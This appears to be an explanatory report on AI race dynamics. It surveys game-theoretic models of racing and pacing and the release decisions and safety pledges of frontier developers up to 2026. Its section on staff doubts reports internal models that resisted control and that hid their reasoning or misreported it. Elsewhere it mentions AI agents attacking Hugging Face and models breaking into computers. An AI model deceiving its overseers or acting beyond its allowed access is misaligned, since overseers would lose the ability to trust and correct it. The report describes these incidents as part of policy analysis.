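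Whether the leader waits also depends on the length of its lead. With a hazard of 0.12, a leader at the threshold waits for its rival if its lead is below about 1.6 units, which a racing laggard would close in about 3.2 years. During the wait, the leader's profit grows at only 0.05 a year because the laggard keeps gaining on it. If the lead is longer than 1.6 units, the wait is too long to be worthwhile, and the leader races forever. If the hazard is above 0.15, the leader waits regardless of the size of its lead.

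A longer lead makes the leader safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it can make the leader race in Fudenberg and Koh's. One reason is that the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model ends when somebody wins, so a leader can use its advantage to take precautions and still win. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish, and a leader that waits gives up its lead and the profits that come from it.

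A late start can also make pacing impossible. Two firms that are level and already above the threshold remain in danger while they wait for safety to catch up. At a hazard of 0.12, they will pause only if the wait is shorter than about 0.6 years. At 0.20, they will wait up to about two years. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, they race, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

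If the hazard is constant, a leader either starts waiting immediately or never waits. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, a leader may race a little further before it stops, accepting more danger for itself and its rival in exchange for a larger profit.

### Hidden progress

Firms often have more advanced systems in their laboratories than on the market. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag before a new system becomes public and begins to generate profit and risk. A firm could then race in secret, breaking an understanding to pace. By the time its rival noticed, the firm would have a lead that the rival could not close just by racing too.

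In the numerical example, the longest lag at which pacing can survive depends on the hazard.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.11 | 1.4 years |
| 0.12 | 3.2 years |
| 0.14 | 9.8 years |
| 0.15 or more | Any |

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator based at the company. Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy usually reduces danger, but in their model teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close gives the leader a reason to cut precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep adjusting their speed, and each can slow down knowing that it will soon notice if the other speeds up. Whether openness helps therefore depends partly on whether developers still have time to respond to what they learn.

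In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) present a companion model in which a firm that stops cannot restart, and the danger comes from developing new systems rather than from having them. The danger ends only when both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, and each knows the other is rational, competition can push the frontier further than a monopolist would, but only up to a limit. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither gains by stopping first.

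When a firm also doubts that its rival will ever stop, faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because the rival will find out sooner. But a firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so each firm may prefer to stop second. If the firms trust each other little enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

### When a bigger disaster doesn't deter

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a high enough hazard gives firms a reason to hold back. Tan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models two identical players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. The "leader" is whichever player deploys first.

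Suppose deploying AGI costs $10 billion and has an 80% chance of being safe. Safe AGI is worth $50 billion to the first player and nothing to the second, and a disaster costs each of them $200 billion. The first player can expect to lose $10 billion (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10). The second avoids the cost of deployment but still suffers in a disaster, so it can expect to lose $40 billion (0.2 × 200). Each player would therefore rather go first, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

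Because a disaster costs both players the same, its cost does not affect a player's choice between going first and going second. In the example, players rush to deploy whenever the prize is worth more than $12.5 billion, but deployment has a positive expected value only above $62.5 billion. Tan calls the range in between, where players rush despite a negative expected value, the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this region. If a disaster cost $400 billion, the lower limit would stay the same and the upper limit would rise to $112.5 billion.

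A player that thinks it is the safer of the two has even more reason to hurry. If it believes its rival's system has only a 70% chance of being safe, going first reduces its expected loss from disaster by $20 billion. That is more than the $10 billion cost of deployment, so it would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. This motive grows stronger the more the player fears a disaster.

Tan's result depends on each player assuming that if it waits, the other will deploy anyway, and no more safely. Tan defends this as a description of a race already under way. But a leader that can reduce the danger by pausing has to take the size of the danger into account, as it does in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Sharing the prize would also help, and in the numerical example the suicide region disappears if the second player gets about 44% of the value of safe AGI.

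Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantages of moving first can lead firms to deploy too early, particularly when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait so that they can learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk themselves. A laggard might then benefit from being behind, and too few firms might enter the market.

### More competitors and a larger prize

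*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on the number of firms rather than on who is ahead. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the risk of doom. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the risk of doom rises.

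They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size. Above it, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt firms even if they stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is close to Tan's argument, except that here the result depends on the number of rivals.

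Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom also depends on whether the race is above or below the critical size. With few competitors, firms may use extra resources to improve safety as well as speed, so limiting their computing power could do harm.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a race speeds up development in one takeoff scenario. The takeoff begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical laboratories choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three, and each laboratory's development contributes a third of the hazard. A lagging laboratory's work would therefore add danger even if that laboratory never reached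 the frontier, unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Racing laboratories devote 50% of their computing power to capability research, take 18 months to get through the takeoff period, and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they would devote 0.06% to capability research and take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

These outcomes differ for two reasons. Each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates, because its rivals bear the rest. Each also wants to arrive before its rivals to improve its chance of winning the commercial prize. Gan measures the combined effect by how much cumulative hazard must fall for a laboratory to accept one more month of delay. A reduction of 0.0025 is enough under the common rule, but a racing laboratory requires about 0.083, of which 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

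The contest's share of the difference in catastrophe risk depends on which force one removes first.

| Force removed first | Risk after removing the first force | Risk after removing both | Share due to the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest | 12% | 6% | 91% |
| The uncounted hazard | 33% | 6% | 39% |

The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private gain from speed, including a better chance of the prize, three times as much weight relative to the hazard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share would be 69% or 20%, depending on the order, with an average of 44%.

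Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would devote 50% of their computing power to research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, and how much a common rule could then change, but it doesn't show that real developers race this fast.

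If only one laboratory adopted the slow pace, its rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down in response to a credible commitment, but in Gan's scenario the response is too small to replace a rule that binds everyone.

More safety work doesn't remove the incentive to race either. If all laboratories had to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, they would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. But laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead and each would bear the full risk its research added. In practice, laboratories publish with a delay and keep some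 work private, and their findings also reach foreign rivals.

### A race between a leading state and a lagging one

Position also matters in the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Two states each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If the winner raced, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that hurts both states, but there is no catastrophe if the winner paused.

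Suppose the winner takes everything, and one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. The next table compares this case with a race between equals. It gives the loss from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

| Cost of a catastrophe | Two equal states | One state ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
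| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

At a cost of 2, the leader can pause and still win 62% of the time against a laggard that races. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which is worth the risk. At a cost of 5, racing would improve the laggard's chances just as much, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.12 to 0.04, where a safe win is worth 1. Roussel and colleagues describe racing in such cases as a "suicide mission" for the laggard.

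As in contests without disasters, the laggard takes a risk to improve a poor chance of winning, but here it must also weigh its share of the harm from a catastrophe. A clear lead can therefore make a mutual pause easier to reach. At a cost of 5, two equal states need to trust each other to pause, because each would race if it expected the other to. When one state is well ahead, it pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then does best to pause too.

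In the model, each state makes only one decision, between two options. A state that could slow down a little, or change its mind after seeing what its rival did, might behave differently.

### What managers with careers might change

Every player in these models is a single firm or state that pursues its own payoff. Nobody judges a manager's ability or can dismiss a manager. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms' only doubt about each other is whether a rival will ever stop. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a ruling party also wants to stay in power, which may conflict with the state's long-term interest, but they leave this out of their model. The effects of career concerns described below are therefore inferences, not results of the models.

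Suppose the leading firm in the example with a hazard of 0.12 is at the threshold with a lead of half a unit. Waiting for its rival would take a year and be worth 6.36 years of present profit, while racing would be worth 5.88, so the firm should wait. But suppose its chief executive earns a fixed salary and will lose her job as soon as the firm loses its lead. Her salary, discounted at the same rate as the firm's profits, is worth 0.88 years' pay if she waits and 2.70 if she races, so she would race, leaving the firm and everyone else worse off.

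If her job were secure, pacing would be worth 4 years' pay, and she would want to pace even more than the owners do. She might also want to pace when they would not. At a hazard of 0.05, the owners would prefer both firms to race, but two secure executives on fixed salaries would both be better off pacing, since a disaster would end their pay and faster growth would not raise it. Pacing would reduce the owners' profit, but it might benefit the public, because the firms in the model ignore the harm a disaster does to outsiders.

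A retention threshold might matter most when a laggard catches up. The laggard races in any case and does no harm while it is behind. The pacing profile requires it to slow down once it draws level, but an executive whose board will keep her only if she takes the lead would have reason to keep racing. A rival that expected this would have less reason to wait for her.

Gambling for resurrection also requires other people to bear much of the loss. An executive who expects to be dismissed loses little if an accident later destroys her industry's profits, but she has much more to lose from a disaster that could kill her. The motive therefore better explains why she would risk lawsuits, data leaks or financial losses than why she would knowingly risk extinction, unless she thinks extinction is very unlikely.

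Executives' concern for their reputations could favour either racing or pacing. If a board believes that only weak executives pause, a capable executive may race to avoid looking weak, as in Chen's model of agents who know their own ability. If the board compares executives with their peers, an average executive may be safest doing what most of the others do. Where racing and pacing are both equilibria, this conformity could keep an industry racing after its firms would prefer to pace, or help it keep pacing once most firms have started.

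## Release decisions by leading and trailing AI developers

When an AI developer finishes a new model, its executives decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards. The patterns described so far would lead them to different decisions.

| Pattern | Who should show it | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive caution | A developer with a good reputation that a public failure could damage | Hold back a product that would benefit its owners |
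| Conformity | A developer that expects worse treatment for failing alone than for failing with its peers | Release when peers do, with similar safeguards, even if it privately thinks another choice is better |
| Gambling for resurrection | A developer or executive about to lose their position | Release early with weak safeguards, if others will bear much of the harm |
| Choice of variance | Any laggard, even if nobody is judging its ability | Take bigger risks than the leader |

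These predictions overlap. A trailing developer that rushes out a flawed product may be fighting to survive, copying its rivals or taking an ordinary commercial risk. To tell these apart, we need to know where the developer stood at the time, who was judging it, what it could lose if the release failed, and who else bore the risk. A rushed release is a gamble for resurrection only if the developer or its executives would have lost their position by waiting, a success could have saved that position, and others would have borne much of the loss from a failure.

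Career concerns also require somebody who can dismiss the decision-maker. Elon Musk controls xAI and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so nobody can easily dismiss either of them. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The public evidence is therefore mostly about companies trying to impress customers, investors and governments, not executives protecting their jobs.

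### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google announced LaMDA, a capable chatbot, in May 2021, 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but let only a limited number of people try it. CNBC reported that employees asked in December 2022 whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied that Google was moving more conservatively because wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for it than for a small start-up.

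Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement for it contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Reuters reported that Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public six weeks after the announcement. According to Bloomberg, an employee who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and a manager had overruled reviewers who thought it wasn't ready.

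Google's early restraint resembles excessive caution. The company was a leader in the research, billions of people relied on its search engine, and an embarrassing failure would have hurt it far more than a start-up. But an earlier release may not have benefited Google's owners. A chatbot that answers questions directly might have reduced advertising income from search, and each answer cost more to produce than a page of search results.

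With Bard, Google accepted a risk after ChatGPT appeared that its managers had been unwilling to take two months earlier, although chatbots were no more reliable than before. This suggests that Google's position relative to OpenAI affected its decision. But Bard wasn't a gamble for resurrection, because Google was not about to lose its search business and its own shareholders bore the $100 billion loss. The decision is consistent with a laggard's greater willingness to take risks. It is also consistent with conformity, because people had already seen ChatGPT make mistakes and might have judged Google's less harshly, though investors evidently did not.

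### Grok 4 and its late safety report

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after an earlier version had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. It didn't publish a model card, the usual report on a model's safety tests, until 20 August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the omission.

A developer that is behind might cut corners in this way, but whether xAI was behind depends on the measure. xAI was founded only in 2023 and had far fewer customers than OpenAI. But Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Grok 4 first for overall capability when it came out.

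xAI also seems to have suffered little from the failure. Within a week of the antisemitic posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same limit it set for Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that expects such mild consequences has little reason to be cautious, whether it leads or trails. There is no public evidence that xAI needed a lucky result to survive.

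A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers' safety practices, found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team and no procedure connecting dangerous test results to release decisions. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest models. xAI's practices were weak both when its model led the rankings and when it trailed, which suggests a lasting company policy more than a reaction to falling behind.

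### Open-weight releases from behind the frontier

Several trailing developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download these open-weight models, modify them and run them without the developer's filters, and the developer can't recall them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity.

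Such a release meets one condition for a resurrection gamble, because victims of misuse bear much of the harm. It usually doesn't meet the others. For example, Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026, when the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that it was about six months behind the best closed models. Amazon makes most of its money from other businesses and would have survived without Ergo.

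Many companies publish their models' weights as a regular business strategy. A developer can't charge much for a model that is worse than its rivals', but releasing it for free may attract users and customers for its other services. Trailing may therefore make open release more attractive even to a developer that isn't desperate.

OpenAI is a useful comparison because it has released weights as a leading developer. In July 2025 it postponed an open-weight model for further safety tests, and Altman explained that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published the weights in August, when it was already selling stronger closed models. It could wait because its income didn't depend on the release.

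### Four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released its fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks on 18 November 2026. Google's position changed during those weeks, so the pace is not clear evidence of a trailing developer rushing to catch up. Artificial Analysis ranked one of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, first in the world on 28 October, when only selected users had access to it, and ranked the latest, Gemini 4 Neon, third.

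Google therefore kept releasing models quickly both when it was ahead and when it was slightly behind. Neon did coding tasks about as well as two Anthropic models at about half the cost, so Google may have been offering different models to different customers. Frequent releases would be evidence of greater risk only if Google had shortened its testing or weakened its safeguards to keep up the pace, and the release dates don't show that it did. Google is also unlikely to be fighting for survival, because it has other businesses.

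### Limited releases by choice and under orders

Leading AI developers have sometimes restricted their strongest models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in almost every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote working attacks that exploited them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Some developers judged such systems too consequential to release without strong restrictions.

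Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public in June 2026. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it on national security grounds. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a similar intervention at OpenAI, which at first gave only "trusted partners" access to GPT-5.6 because the government wanted time to assess it. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

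Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos, but the government imposed the suspension of Fable 5 and requested the limited preview of GPT-5.6. Only the Mythos restriction is evidence that a leading developer will hold back on its own. Later cases are harder to classify, because a company that has seen the government suspend a rival's model may restrict its own before anyone asks. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, also calls for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

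Even the Mythos restriction does not clearly show excessive caution in the career-concerns sense. A release could have harmed people around the world, so the restriction may have been right for the public and for Anthropic's owners, who would have faced lawsuits and regulation after a serious attack. To show that the caution was excessive, we would need evidence that Anthropic expected a wider release to benefit its owners but refused mainly because a failure would make the company or its executives look incompetent.

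Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has often held back to follow its mission, giving up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees only in part. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that means giving something up, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

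OpenAI was not always careful when it was at or near the front. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. Months later, OpenAI's models started breaking into other organizations' computers. Anthropic was a close rival, and in models of contests, both competitors may take risks when they are nearly level. The report doesn't show whether this rivalry was why the executives dismissed the warnings.

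On the day of the New York Times report, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay would postpone stock-market investors' judgement of its executives. But according to Basu, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it still faced pressure to show results.

### Staff who doubt that the strongest models are safe

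In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Some staff thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models.

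Several sources feared that executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

Career-concerns models usually require evidence about what people privately believe, and this report supplies some. It shows that people inside the leading companies saw dangers that outsiders couldn't easily observe. But two dozen sources can't show how common these doubts are among thousands of employees, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The people who decide on releases may also see the evidence differently than these sources do. At the time of the report, the companies had not yet made the releases their staff feared.

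Unreleased models can still be dangerous. Mills notes that they caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hidden-progress version of Fudenberg and Koh's race assumes that a system creates risk only once it becomes public, but the Hugging Face attack shows that this assumption can fail. A leader that releases its models cautiously may still take large risks when training them or using them internally, so its release decisions alone can make it look safer than it is.

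### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for managing severe risks from its models. The April 2025 version lets the company adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

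Anthropic's October 2024 policy already had a similar clause. If a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some made their restraint depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it.

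Similar changes by four companies may reflect conformity, but they could also be a direct response to competition. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers without making the world much safer, because its rivals carry on. That would give it a reason to follow its rivals even if nobody judged its ability or character. Reputational conformity requires the developer to expect less blame for weak safeguards because other companies have them too.

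The conditions in OpenAI's clause fit the competitive explanation better than conformity. If a rival's model is much less capable, its weak safeguards don't give criminals the abilities of OpenAI's model. Relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would then increase the overall risk, so the clause should not apply. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards anyway and defended the decision by citing normal industry practice, conformity would be the better explanation.

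Under these clauses, a trailing developer's release can also affect people other than its own customers. If the developer catches up and releases a dangerous model with few protections, the leaders may have grounds to reduce theirs, which would expose the public to risk from all of them.

Copying can also make developers safer. Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The evaluators here are prospective employees, and developers copy each other to look good to them. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may mention a practice partly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

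### Calls to pace development

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said within days of each other that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that all of this support was conditional on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together and verifiably. No company promised to pause first, and none defined what would start or end a pause.

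In September, Amodei (2026) made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal by harmful means. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

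The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees to check its safety practices while it trained its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. By November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei was also proposing legislation.

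According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon said they supported pacing. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools pacing would require.

Critics drew attention to who had made the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Others have warned that government intervention could protect established companies and their profits.

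A pacing rule that slows all companies equally preserves the leader's lead, but one that limits only the most advanced models lets laggards catch up, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which sounds closer to a rule that slows everyone equally. The proposal could still be sincere, since a leader could want both a safer industry and a secure lead.

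Support from competitors is also weak evidence about what they would do. A company gives up little by agreeing that everyone should slow down if no company has to slow down alone. A developer that privately preferred to race might still say it supported pacing, because refusing would look reckless. Commitments that require a sacrifice before rivals have agreed, such as letting outsiders watch a company train its models, are more informative.

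Companies that want to slow down together may hesitate for legal reasons. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. Even if a court would eventually allow a joint pause, fear of an investigation could prevent one. Felstead recommends legislation or official guidance clarifying which kinds of cooperation are legal. Until then, the lack of an agreement doesn't prove that developers would rather race.

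### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

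The signers interpreted the Accord differently from the government. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Gan notes that the Accord contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, the Accord's audits could reduce risk if they led to more safety work, but they would not slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much from moving faster.

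The companies that signed the Accord made the same public choice, but we can infer little from this about their reasons. The president had gathered them around one table, so refusing would have been conspicuous, and signing carried little risk because there were no penalties. xAI and Anthropic accepted the same text although reviewers had graded their safety practices very differently. Conformity would be easier to detect in what the companies do next, for example if they all adopted the weakest form of outside evaluation that the text permits.

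### Whether trailing developers have weaker practices

The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index gives the broadest comparison. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The table shows the results overall and in three of the areas. "Existential safety" covers plans for preventing a loss of control over very advanced AI.

| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
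|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | F | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F | C− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D− | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F | F |

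The three developers with the strongest models also had the three highest scores, averaging 2.32 compared with 0.75 for the other six. Trailing developers had weaker practices on this measure, but the gap doesn't show that falling behind was the cause.

Part of the gap may reflect how much companies disclose. The five companies that answered the institute's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places. Answering was one of the indicators, and it also let companies describe practices they hadn't published. Z.ai and Alibaba were only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind for current harms, but they failed on risk assessment, which depends heavily on documented testing.

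Resources also matter, because some of the tests reviewers look for, such as trials of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, require money and specialist staff. Limited resources may help explain Mistral's score, but Meta and Alibaba are rich and still scored well below the leaders.

Regulation doesn't have a consistent effect on the grades either. Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI laws. The reviewers thought the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. They criticized Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI, so leaders' attitudes may matter more than regulation at some companies.

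Business models can affect safety ratings even when two developers are equally careful. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how often models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. It tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models locally without separate safety filters. This is a realistic test of what a determined criminal could do, but because many trailing developers publish weights, a lower score may result from that choice rather than from less effort to train a safe model.

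Changes within one company are more informative than differences between companies, because a company's culture and resources usually change slowly. Between the last two editions of the index, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, while Meta's rose. Meta improved while it was still behind, contrary to a simple theory that laggards neglect safety. OpenAI's grade fell although it remained one of the leaders. The index can't yet support a strong conclusion about the effect of leading or trailing, because few companies have clearly moved between the two since it began in 2024.

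### Why leaders may still create the larger danger

The ratings compare developers' precautions, but the danger also depends on what their models can do. Suppose a leader's safeguards have a 1% chance of failing, and a failure would cause 1,000 units of damage. A laggard's safeguards have a 10% chance of failing, but its model is weaker, so a failure would cause 50 units. The expected damage is 10 units from the leader and 5 from the laggard, even though the laggard's safeguards are ten times as likely to fail.

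Recent events support this concern. Mythos could find thousands of vulnerabilities, and unreleased models from the leading companies have already caused serious incidents. The companies with the best grades are also the first to discover dangerous abilities, before anyone has much experience controlling them. Even Anthropic received only a D+ for existential safety. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said in the Future of Life Institute's summary that companies were now planning to release new systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

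Leaders can also increase the danger by making others hurry. Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise safety standards more effectively if it leads, but concedes that leading speeds up the whole field. He adds that a company can have some influence on its rivals without leading. Mowshowitz replies that this weakens the case for racing to lead, particularly if even the best current safety practices are inadequate.

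The laggard becomes more dangerous as it catches up. If the laggard in the example reached the leader's capability without improving its safeguards, its expected damage would rise from 5 to 100. If it also published the weights, it could not correct the mistake later. A leader that holds back its model therefore gives other people time to prepare, for example by fixing the vulnerabilities the model has found. They would have about half a year before open-weight models had similar cybersecurity abilities, by Epoch AI's estimate.
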